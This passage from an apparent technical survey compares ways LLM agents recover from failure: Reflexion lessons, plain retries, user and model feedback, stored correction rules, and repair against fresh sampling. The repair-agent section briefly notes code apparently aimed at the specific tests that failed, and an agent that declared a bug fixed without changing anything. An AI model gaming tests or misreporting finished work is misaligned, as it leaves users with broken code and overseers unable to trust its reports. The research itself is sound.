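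The HumanEval result, 91% against 80%, made the method well known. The agent had no access to the official tests. It wrote up to six tests of its own for each problem and stopped once a program passed them, so it never wrote a lesson about a wrong program that its tests missed. This explains the loss on MBPP, where 16.3% of the Python programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

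To measure the effects of tests and lessons separately, Reflexion removed each in turn on the 50 hardest Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% with a single program, 60% with tests but no lessons, 52% with lessons but no tests, and 68% with both. Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was already right, and its edits broke some correct ones. The gain from 60% to 68% is only four problems, so the experiment is better evidence that lessons need a reliable check of the program than of how much they add.

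Later work shows the same dependence on the evaluator. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), models judged their own answers, and the smaller model never judged one to be wrong, so it never wrote a lesson. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) adapted Reflexion to write lessons during a single attempt, after each malformed call. This version did not beat plain ReAct on any of four older models. GPT-4o, for example, solved 35% of the solvable tasks with lessons and 40% without. About two-thirds of the attempts ended when the agent made a well-formed call that broke a rule of the task, which lessons about call format do little to prevent.

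Two of the original experiments showed no benefit. StarChat-beta, a small open model, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without Reflexion. On WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the lessons weren't helping. They concluded that the task needed more varied exploration than the agent's lessons encouraged.

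### Lessons against a plain retry

An agent that tries each task six times will solve more tasks than one that tries once, even without lessons. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave Reflexion and a plain retry the same first attempt and up to five more. It tested both methods on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a set of short tasks on simple web pages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts.

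| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | GLM-4.7-FlashX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, plain retry | 87.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| MiniWoB, Reflexion | 88.9 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| WebShop, plain retry | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| WebShop, Reflexion | 51 | 55 | 46 |

So Reflexion no longer always fails on WebShop. GPT-5.4 nano gained 16 points there (95% interval 8 to 25), while GLM-4.7-FlashX did slightly worse with lessons on both sets of tasks. The comparison matches the number of attempts but doesn't account for the writing and reading of lessons, which a later section does.

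In one WebShop case, the written lesson kept the agent pursuing the wrong approach for all six attempts. When it simply retried without a written lesson, the agent tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt.

Bai and colleagues also retested HotPotQA, using GPT-4o-mini. Plain retries raised its score from 36% to 50% over five attempts, whereas the 2023 agents never recovered a failed question that way. With lessons, the agent led by one or two points in the middle attempts but finished at 49%. On ALFWorld, the agent finished at 76.1% with lessons and 74.6% without. When the harness hid the lessons at random before a quarter of the later attempts, the agent reached 81.3%, though the intervals for these final differences include zero.

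The agents with and without lessons solved similar numbers of ALFWorld tasks, but not all the same ones. The agent with lessons solved 15 that the other missed, and missed 13 that the other solved. Lessons reduced exact repeats of the previous actions from 37.6% of retries to 10.9%, but most of the changed attempts still failed. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) describes a similar partial effect in small code models, where reflection made the models less likely to stay close to the failed program, but not by enough to justify the extra computation.

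To address this, Bai and colleagues had the model list several possible plans after each failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. After one failed purchase of make-up, the model kept the shade it had selected successfully. It assigned three of five attempts to a different product, two to rechecking the first one, and none to repeating the failed attempt unchanged. It bought the right product on its next attempt. This method beat the plain retry in all six settings, although the gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

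### False lessons

When the only feedback is that the attempt failed, the model has to work out the cause from the transcript. If it gets the cause wrong, the harness stores the mistaken lesson and shows it to the actor before the next attempt. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for such cases in published logs of GPT-3.5-turbo on ALFWorld. Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one lesson, 16 had stalled, meaning that at least half of each task's lessons after the first were near copies of earlier ones.

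Those 16 tasks produced 121 lessons, none of which named the object in its task. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 lessons from that task were about a tomato and a microwave, even though every attempt began with the correct task description.

Dixit and colleagues then replaced the open-ended diagnosis with a list, compiled by ordinary code, of the commands that had returned "Nothing happens" and the commands the agent had repeated. The model wrote its next plan from that list. The share of lessons that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average share of near copies fell from 64% to 10%.

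The agent still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts. Without lessons it solved 2, both on the first attempt, while the original runs with lessons had needed seven and eight attempts for those tasks. GPT-4o-mini named the right object in every lesson under ordinary Reflexion and also solved 2. An accurate account of the failure was therefore not enough to solve most of these tasks.

The extracted signals may not account for all of the 86%, because the new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects. The paper is also inconsistent about the original runs, giving an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the stalled tasks but elsewhere counting none of them as solved. If the agent did solve them eventually, its lessons did less harm than the paper suggests, since it failed 14 of the 16 in ten attempts without lessons.

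Newer models can still draw a bad lesson from a failure they describe accurately, because the failure may have been bad luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 current models on 256 invented office routines, each with two interchangeable tools. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed one succeeding 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, the agent chose the better tool, which failed with a temporary error. The model wrote a lesson from that run, and then a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run with the log in view.

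The models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they saw the lesson and in 0.4% when they saw an irrelevant note instead. The lesson raised this rate by 4.2 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and by 18.1 points when it did not. Switching is easier to defend in the second case, because a recent failure could mean that the tool is still broken.

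The estimated effect was largest, at 35 points, in one of a group of six models that included Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. It was below 10 points in the five models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The rate of wrong choices also depended on the instructions for writing the lesson. The standard instructions used a separate prompt for failed runs. The rate fell to 7.5% when that prompt included three more sentences instructing the model to judge the decision by what the agent had known beforehand. It fell to 3.1% when a single prompt covered both successes and failures and let the model answer that nothing needed to change. In these tests a failure never meant that a tool had got worse, so it's unclear whether the single prompt would also suppress lessons that an agent needs.

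A false lesson can last because the agent stops collecting evidence against it. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records that a service always fails with a certain parameter. The agent then avoids that call and never finds out that it works. The survey suggests requiring such a lesson to cite several actual failures, which would also have stopped the models in Nakayashiki's test from generalising from a single failure.

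Other lessons leave out a condition. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), an agent had to go back before starting a new search, but it recorded the lesson as a rule to always go back from a results page. A lesson can also repeat the original mistake. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that uses a forbidden payment method, has it rejected, and blames the order of its steps. Its lesson recommends changing the order of the steps but keeping the same payment method. The paper's remedy is to have a different model write the lesson and to store it only if every reviewer approves.

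### Lesson, transcript or extracted signal

If the model can misread its own transcript, the harness could skip the lesson and show the transcript itself. Shinn and colleagues found that adding a reflection to the latest transcript raised the HotPotQA score by 8 points over the transcript alone. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches more thoroughly, using 75 real bugs from 12 Python projects.

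GPT-5.4-mini tried to fix each bug six times, with at most eight responses per attempt, and 181 attempts failed. The researchers retried each failure from the original code under five conditions. The plain retry received only the original prompt. The others added a shortened transcript, a lesson the model wrote from that shortened transcript, a signal extracted by ordinary code, or both the lesson and the signal. The signal listed the failing tests, the error lines and the files the agent had changed.

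| Added to the retry | Bugs fixed | Difference from plain retry, in points (95% interval) | Fixes that failed another test | Fixed, with no other test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | – | 3 of 54 | 28.2% |
| Transcript | 39.2% | +9.4 (−0.5 to +18.9) | 11 of 71 | 33.1% |
| Lesson | 37.2% | +7.2 (−2.3 to +17.4) | 3 of 67 | 35.6% |
| Signal | 35.4% | +5.5 (−1.2 to +12.8) | 9 of 64 | 30.4% |
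| Lesson and signal | 39.8% | +9.9 (+1.5 to +19.1) | 16 of 72 | 30.9% |

Every kind of memory did better than the plain retry, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Whether the agent fixed the bug depended far more on the failure than on the kind of memory. Of the 181 failures, 63 were not fixed under any of the five conditions, and 17 were fixed under all of them.

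The lesson did no better than the transcript it summarised. It scored 1.7 points lower (95% interval for the difference −8.7 to +4.9), and 3.5 points lower (−14.1 to +8.2) when the researchers repeated the test with the larger GPT-5.4. Writing the lesson also takes an extra model call. A plain retry with GPT-5.4-mini cost about 2.1 cents. Adding the transcript raised that by 0.4 cents, while adding the lesson raised it by 0.9 cents.

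In 92.8% of failures, the lesson named a file that the official fix changes. But among failed attempts that had edited any files, 95% had already edited the right file, and 96% of the lessons named it. In one case, the agent had declared a bug in the Tornado web framework finished without changing anything. The lesson named the right file and a likely cause, with a note that the model could not confirm the cause without seeing the source. All five retries fixed the bug, including the plain one.

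Memory, if it helps, may do so mainly by getting the agent to edit the code at all. Plain retries changed no source file in 30.9% of cases, compared with 13.8% for retries with the transcript. Since every kind of memory began with a notice that the last attempt had failed, the notice alone might have made the difference. Ye and colleagues tested this by running new retries with only the notice.

The notice had no significant effect. GPT-5.4-mini fixed 28% of bugs with a plain retry, 31% with the notice, 37% with the lesson and 43% with the transcript. The transcript's 12.2-point advantage over the notice was significant, although the run stopped early and covered 156 of the 181 failures. GPT-5.4 fixed 48%, 41%, 47% and 58%, in the same order, and none of the differences was significant. Neither model showed any sign of the harm that Gumaan measured when much smaller models saw their failed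 calls.

The lesson looks better when fixes are checked against each project's full set of tests, but only if tests of formatting and timing are included. The researchers had counted a bug as fixed if the code passed the tests that reveal it. When they later ran the other tests too, fixes made after seeing the transcript or the signal more often failed a test that the official fix passes. A model that sees exactly how the last attempt failed may write code aimed at the tests it failed, and the lesson might protect against this because it contains only a summary of the output. Without the formatting and timing tests, the lesson's gain over a plain retry is 6.7 points and the transcript's is 6.1, which is practically the same.

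Summarising may be more useful when there are many attempts to learn from. Chandra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 practise on dozens of versions of a catapult puzzle and condense its successes and failures into a short list of strategies and mistakes, with a cause and a correction for each mistake. In one mistake, the agent kept adjusting a ball's position in small steps where tiny changes made the landing point jump. The correction was to try the midpoint between two positions.

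On new versions of the puzzle, the agent solved 11% with no memory, 62.9% with transcripts of two similar past attempts, and 82.7% with the list. The list was less than half as long as the two transcripts but drew on far more attempts, so the result doesn't show that a summary of one failure is better than its transcript.

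## Corrections from people and from other models

Unlike a lesson written after a failed attempt, which can draw only on the transcript, a person's correction can add new information. For example, when the calendar assistant books the review for the wrong Tuesday, the call is valid and the calendar returns a success message, so the user has to supply the correction ("I meant the 8th"). The agent then has to move the existing event, because a second `create_event` call would leave the user with two reviews.

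Similar mistakes can do more damage. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a database command that should delete inactive users. Without its final condition, the command becomes `DELETE FROM users`, which runs without an error and deletes every user.

They planted errors like this in 2,000 answers and asked models to improve them, with and without simulated user feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. In real conversations, it raised the share from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen, although the automatic judge agreed poorly with human annotators on these conversations. A strong model can find many mistakes by rereading, but users still point out some that it misses.

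### What a second model needs to know

A second model can play the user's part only if it has information that the first one lacks. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on 30 tasks that require specialist knowledge. Each task has a rubric, a list of requirements that a good answer must meet. The researchers took the requirements that a model's first answer failed and counted how many its best later answer met.

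| What the model received before trying again | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a notice that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Criticism from a model without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Criticism from a model with the rubric | 73.8% |

Criticism written without the rubric helped no more than a fresh attempt. The last row resembles the guided refinement in REFINEBENCH, where the feedback also revealed part of the grading criteria. Real users often know what they will accept, so this setup isn't artificial, but an agent can't get the same benefit by asking just any other model for feedback.

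A model can sometimes correct its mistake when told only that it failed, if it can work out the cause. On two sets of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate was 17 to 26 percentage points higher with this minimal feedback than with the same number of independent attempts.

### Measuring the value of comments

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MINT*, made an early attempt to measure tool use and user feedback separately. They chose 586 problems in reasoning, programming and household tasks. A model had at most five turns. In each turn it could run Python code or propose a solution, but it could make at most two proposals. After a wrong first proposal, a simulated user replied only that it was wrong. In a second version, GPT-4 played a more helpful user and commented on the model's work.

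Across 20 models, each extra turn of tool use raised the success rate by roughly 1 to 8 percentage points, and comments from GPT-4 raised it by 2 to 17. GPT-3.5 solved 2.7% of the problems in one turn, 36.2% in five turns and 51.4% in five turns with comments. A higher success rate in one turn did not guarantee a higher one in five. Claude 2 solved more problems than the smaller Claude Instant in one turn (26.4% against 12.1%) but fewer in five (39.9% against 45.9%).

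GPT-3.5's scores rise steeply partly because the researchers removed the problems it had finished within two turns, which lowered its early scores. The simulated comments, however, seem to be a fair substitute for human ones. GPT-3.5 solved 32.7% of problems after one comment from a person and 33.6% after one from GPT-4.

MINT provides comments in addition to the tool's output, so it cannot show the effect of comments alone. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) varied the two separately on 1,140 Python problems. Models had ten turns to correct a program and always saw compiler errors. Test results and comments could each be absent, limited or full, which gave nine combinations.

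GPT-4o wrote the comments. As a novice, it mostly restated the errors that the compiler and tests had found. As an expert, it compared the program with a correct solution and explained what to change without revealing the solution. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within ten turns for seven of the settings.

| Feedback | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
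| None, one attempt | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 | 21.8 |
| Compiler errors only | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 | 21.8 |
| Some tests | 60.3 | 60.5 | 56.2 | 22.9 |
| All tests | 70.5 | 67.6 | 64.8 | 23.0 |
| All tests and novice comments | 72.5 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 30.5 |
| Expert comments, no tests | 89.7 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 61.7 |
| Expert comments and all tests | 92.5 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 55.2 |

Compiler errors did not help because the programs nearly always compiled. Novice comments without tests did not help either, since they had nothing to restate. With tests, novice comments added about two points for GPT-4 but 7.5 for CodeLlama-7B, which had hardly benefited from the raw test results. It seems that weaker models need someone to put a test failure into words, while stronger ones can interpret it themselves.

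Expert comments helped every model the most, but they came from a model that had access to the answer. *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025) uses the same design, with a simulated user that has the full question and a correct solution. The simulated user's feedback improved programs more than the coding model's own criticism did, even when the simulated user was the small GPT-4o-mini. Real users rarely have a finished solution to compare with, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary comment would achieve.

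More feedback can make a model perform worse. CodeLlama-7B did worse when test results accompanied the expert comments, and Qwen1.5-32B fell from 75.9% to 57.1%. Han and colleagues suspect that weaker models have trouble with complex feedback.

### Rewriting a request to a tool retriever

One model can also correct the input to another before any tool runs. An agent with thousands of tools can't fit all their descriptions into its prompt, so a small search model called a *retriever* selects a few. It converts the user's request, *q*, and each tool description, *d*, into lists of numbers, *E*(*q*) and *E*(*d*), and ranks the tools by how similar these are:

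score = sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*d*))

The retriever is fast but has a limited grasp of a complicated request. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Tool Retrieval with Iterative Feedback from Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 read the results and rewrite the request for up to three rounds. Starting from the user's own words, *q*₀, each round *t* works like this:

1. **Retrieve.** The retriever returns the ten tools with the highest scores for *qₜ*.
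2. **Comprehend.** The language model summarises the user's goals, leaving out specific names, and describes what each tool does.
3. **Assess.** It decides which goals the tools can meet, which they can't, and whether the most useful tools are at the top.
4. **Refine.** If the tools cover every goal and the order is right, the model returns "N/A" and the loop ends. Otherwise, it writes *qₜ₊₁*, with more detail about the unmet goals and about how the suitable tools would be used.

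In one case, a user wanted information about proxy servers. The model's first rewrite of the request specified the total number of servers, and the retriever found a tool that checks the status of the proxy service. The second rewrite removed the word "information", which had led the retriever to an unsuitable tool called Retrieve Proxy Information. The model made no further changes in the third round.

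Xu and colleagues tested the method on requests that need several tools from one category, with about 13,000 tools to choose from. An earlier retriever ranked a correct tool first for 68.2% of requests. The new method did so for 85.7% after one round, 87.8% after two and 89.0% after three, while the average time per request rose from 6.1 to 10.3 seconds. In a test of the whole process, an agent using the retrieved tools completed 75.6% of tasks, up from 68.5%.

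Rewriting accounts for only part of the improvement, because Xu and colleagues also trained the retriever on rewritten requests. On two collections of tools that were not in its training data, the share of requests with a correct tool in first place rose by only 2.4 and 1.1 points. The final step is also risky because the model is prompted for "more detailed and personalized content", which it may have to invent. An invented detail does little harm in a search for tools, but the agent should still take the arguments for its tool calls from the user's original request.

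### How faithfully models apply corrections

A correct comment is useful only if the model can act on it, and early models mostly could not. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) asked models to remove up to three named words from a sentence. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence in 38.5% of cases, and the versions with 6.7 billion or fewer did so in at most 8.7%.

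The largest model did better with comments on summaries, where there was no single right answer. It wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and the researchers kept the one most similar to the comment. The kept revisions included at least one point from the comment 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions written without the comment.

The form of the comment matters too. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for correcting factual errors in summaries. A separate detector first picks out the sentences that need a comment. Each comment then quotes the faulty words, explains why they are wrong and suggests a fix. For the calendar, such a comment would quote `2026-12-15`, explain that the user meant the coming Tuesday, and suggest `2026-12-08`.

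On summaries of interviews, GPT-4 improved 13% when told only to make them more accurate, 21% with the detector and the specific comments, and 25% when it commented on every sentence without the detector. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters improved 17% with the detector but only 1% without it. The detector therefore seems to matter mainly for small models, which struggle to find the errors they are supposed to describe.

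Models often fail to correct their mistakes even when the feedback is specific and accurate. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained what had gone wrong. It had the correct answer and often a full solution, but the harness masked the answer in its feedback. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On competition mathematics, the best of them stayed 15 to 25 points below the score they would have reached by using all the sound feedback.

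Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the questions left unsolved by the two Claude versions tested, with and without extended thinking. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the test, to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. They call this resistance, but the model may either ignore the feedback or understand it and still be unable to do the work. The second seems likely for an unfamiliar kind of multiplication in base 16, where no model scored above 20%.

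Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence of the first problem. With four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer could reach the right one within four attempts, but models often kept returning to one or two options. The researchers found no link between this behaviour and the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. They then sampled 25 answers at a time and discarded any that had already failed, which raised scores but did not close the gap.

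Newer models still repeat refuted answers, though less often. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, giving them clues one at a time. When a new clue ruled out a model's previous answer, 14 open models gave the same answer again in 29% to 65% of cases. Four leading commercial models did so in 15% to 29%.

Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. It rated 44% as addressing every point, 34% as addressing some and 22% as addressing none. In the programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the program that had just failed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same program.

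Other revisions change the wrong thing. In one task, an adviser on side jobs had instructions to decline unrelated questions, and a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. Despite feedback that the adviser should have declined, GPT-5.2 answered the question in all five attempts and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then commissions. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

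A revision can also address every point in the feedback and still fail because it breaks a requirement that the previous version met. For example, a revised tool call might correct the date of a review but drop its title. A harness can catch such errors by rerunning all its checks after each correction, including those that passed before.

### When the correction is wrong

Some corrections are mistaken, so an agent should not follow all of them. Wang and colleagues had seven models take turns commenting on GPT-3.5's work. GPT-4's comments raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 15.2 points, but those of another GPT-3.5 version lowered it by 10.4, and those of Llama-2-70B-chat by 14.0. CodeLlama-34B-Instruct was about as bad at the tasks as Llama-2-70B-chat, yet its comments raised the rate by 3.2 points. A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to how useful its comments are. The experiment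 doesn't show how much of the damage came from false statements and how much from vague or distracting ones.

Access to the right answer doesn't guarantee good feedback. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the model writing the feedback was given the answers, but o4-mini still attributed 28% to 31% of the unsolved questions on a broad knowledge test to wrong, ambiguous or incomplete feedback.

A third model could vet each correction, but it may be missing the same information as the agent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better of two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, the judge chose the fixed answer in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. A harness that relied on this judge would reject many good corrections.

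It is safer for an agent to check the parts of a correction that it can. If the user writes "No, Tuesday the 9th", the agent can see from a calendar that 9 December 2026 is a Wednesday. It can't tell whether the day or the date is wrong, so it should ask before moving the event. If the user writes "Tuesday the 8th", the day and date match, and the user has the final say on what the request meant.

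### Corrections meant to last

Users often want a correction to apply to later tasks too. An agent can store the correction and retrieve it next time but still not follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between retrieving corrections and following them, using one person's conversations with coding agents. They built 19 tasks with 29 checks, each based on something the user had already corrected, and averaged the results over six models.

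| How the agent received the earlier corrections | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 31.6% |
| Retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| All rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit criteria, checked during the task | 70.1% |

Selecting only the relevant rules made no difference, so the length of the list was not the main problem. Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it.

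TellOnce turns a correction into a rule and, where possible, into a check that the harness runs. A model decides whether the user's words express a lasting requirement and, if so, records where it applies and any exceptions. For example, "When I say next Tuesday, I always mean the coming one" should become a rule, but "I meant the 8th" should not, because it concerns one booking. The model then compares the new rule with the existing ones and revises or replaces them if necessary.

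Rules without conditions can become ordinary code, such as a check that every event has an end time. The rule about "next Tuesday" depends on what the user wrote, so a model has to judge whether a call complies. Before activating a check, TellOnce generates examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate model call labels the examples without access to the intended labels. TellOnce activates the check only if the two sets of labels match and the check gives the right result on every example. If no reliable check is possible, the agent still receives a clear rule as text.

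During a later task, the harness can block a forbidden action or prompt the agent for a revision. It limits the number of revisions and records any violation that remains. The user's current instructions take precedence over stored rules.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system with simulated users who corrected the agent during a set of learning tasks but not during the new tasks that followed. The table shows results on ClawArena, one of two benchmarks, as the percentage of responses that broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem is the best competing memory system.

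| Model | No memory | PGMem | Rules as text | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |

The "rules as text" column shows results with the relevant rules that TellOnce had learned, but without its checks. For the two GPT models, well-written rules account for more of the improvement over PGMem than the checks do, while for Claude Haiku 4.5 the checks account for most of it. On the second benchmark, a travel-planning one, the checks reduced violations by less than three points. Task scores hardly changed. TellOnce needs extra model calls, and the comparison does not hold computation equal across methods.

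A lasting rule also prolongs the effect of a correction that is mistaken or applied too widely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, a preference that shouldn't change the recipes other people get. In their sample of real feedback, a model judged that only 47.9% of the comments should apply to everyone who asked the same question. TellOnce limits each rule to a user or project and requires it to be based on the user's own words, but it removes an existing requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it. A user who doesn't know the rule exists may never do that, so stored rules should be easy to see and delete.

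## Refining a failed attempt or starting afresh at the same cost

In each round of refinement, the model reads its failed attempt and writes another, often with a criticism or a lesson in between. It could instead use the same tokens to make one or more new attempts from the original task. Refinement is therefore worthwhile only if it solves more tasks than those new attempts would. The original Self-Refine results don't show whether it does, because Madaan and colleagues compared the method mainly with a single draft.

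### What a repair has to beat

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose an agent writes a correct database query 40% of the time. Two fresh attempts give it a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of at least one correct query. If it instead repairs the first query when that fails, and the repair works with probability *r*, its chance is 0.4 + 0.6*r*, which is higher than 64% only if *r* is above 40%. If the repair takes as much compute as two fresh attempts, because the model also writes a diagnosis, it should be compared with three fresh attempts. Those give a 78.4% chance, so *r* has to be above 64%.

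These thresholds are too strict when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the 40% is an average over equal numbers of easy tasks, which the agent solves 70% of the time, and hard ones, which it solves 10% of the time. Three-quarters of its failures will then be on hard tasks, so a fresh attempt will fix only 25% of failures. A repair therefore has to beat 25%, not 40%. The fairest test is to try both methods on the failed tasks.

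Fresh attempts also have to differ from one another, which rules out greedy decoding, as Gumaan's deletion runs showed.

### Finding the attempt that worked

The formula counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, but the harness still has to find that attempt. It can run programs against tests, and for a mathematics problem it can take the most common answer (majority voting). Neither works well for the calendar assistant. No test can show which Tuesday the user meant, and if the model misreads the request in most of its attempts, majority voting will pick the wrong date. LAST-CQ's sampling variant accepted the first query that returned anything.

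Small models are bad at choosing among their own attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* compared letting the model choose a solution with having the harness count votes, using the same eight solutions to each problem. On school mathematics, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 71.3% by choosing and 79.3% by voting. On competition mathematics, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 52.0% by choosing and 69.3% by voting. At 7 billion parameters, voting was ahead by two points or less, which could be chance. The smallest model picked the first solution on the list about three-quarters of the time.

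### An early comparison in programming

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared self-repair with fresh sampling, using the same total number of programs for each. For self-repair, the model wrote several programs, ran them against the tests, then explained the failures and rewrote the programs that failed. For the baseline, it wrote every program independently.

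On 300 problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges, GPT-4 made the best use of its budget when it wrote many first programs and repaired each one once. Ten first programs with one repair each gave a success rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs without repairs. Two first programs with ten repairs each gave 0.97 times the rate of 22 fresh ones. With more first programs, at least one is more likely to be close enough to a solution for a repair to work.

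Counting programs leaves out the tokens used for explanations. When the researchers counted tokens instead, they found the same broad pattern, although repair looked somewhat less useful when the model worked on one program at a time.

Poor explanations of what went wrong may limit repair. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with explanations from human programmers. Of 80 explanations each, 32 of GPT-4's were obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the programmers'. The programmers had also seen some of GPT-4's explanations, and the comparison doesn't include the cost of their time.

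A problem's difficulty was a poor guide to whether to repair a failed attempt or start afresh. GPT-4's repairs worked 28.8% of the time on introductory problems and 8.6% on competition problems, but fresh attempts also succeed more often on easy problems.

### Small models at equal token cost

Two studies from July 2026 repeated the comparison on small open models. *Sample More, Reflect Less* used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests, GSM8K (school level) and MATH-500 (competition level). It counted every token a method generated, including criticism and reflections. It compared the method's score with that of a majority vote over as many independent answers as the model could generate with the same number of tokens.

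Under ordinary Reflexion, the smallest model approved all its own answers and so made only one attempt at each question. The test therefore used a forced version, which makes the model reflect and retry three times even when it has approved its answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost | Forced Reflexion | Vote at the same cost |
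|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

Voting did better in all 12 comparisons, significantly so in seven. The full study made 36 comparisons, including other methods such as debate between copies of the model. Voting was significantly better in ten of the 36 and significantly worse in none, though only two of those ten differences remained significant after a correction across all 36.

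In five of the six rows, Self-Refine ended with the same score as a single answer, after generating about five or six times as many tokens. Overall, the extra tokens did little harm but didn't improve the results.

Only the forced version of Reflexion did significantly worse than voting, although the paper's subtitle lists Reflexion among the losing methods. The ordinary version, tested on the two smaller models, did not differ significantly from voting. The forced version also makes the model reconsider correct answers, which made up about 89% of the largest model's answers on GSM8K, so it is a poor test of how well a model recovers from a known failure.

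Competition mathematics gave a similar result for some stronger models. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared independent answers with chains of revisions, and independent answers did better for models including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither method received outside feedback, and mathematics suits voting among independent answers because identical answers are easy to count.

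### Anchoring on a failed program

The other July study, *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave models real test failures. It used Qwen2.5-Coder models of the same three sizes on MBPP+, a set of 378 Python tasks. If its first program failed, the model could retry up to eight times, with random sampling. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the end.

| What the retry prompt contained | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
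|---|---|---|---|
| The original task only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Also the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Also the failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Fresh attempts did best with the two smaller models, but the differences for the 7-billion-parameter model could be due to chance. Fresh attempts also used the fewest output tokens at every model size. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they used 49,000 in total, compared with 55,000 for retries with the test output and 122,000 for retries with a diagnosis.

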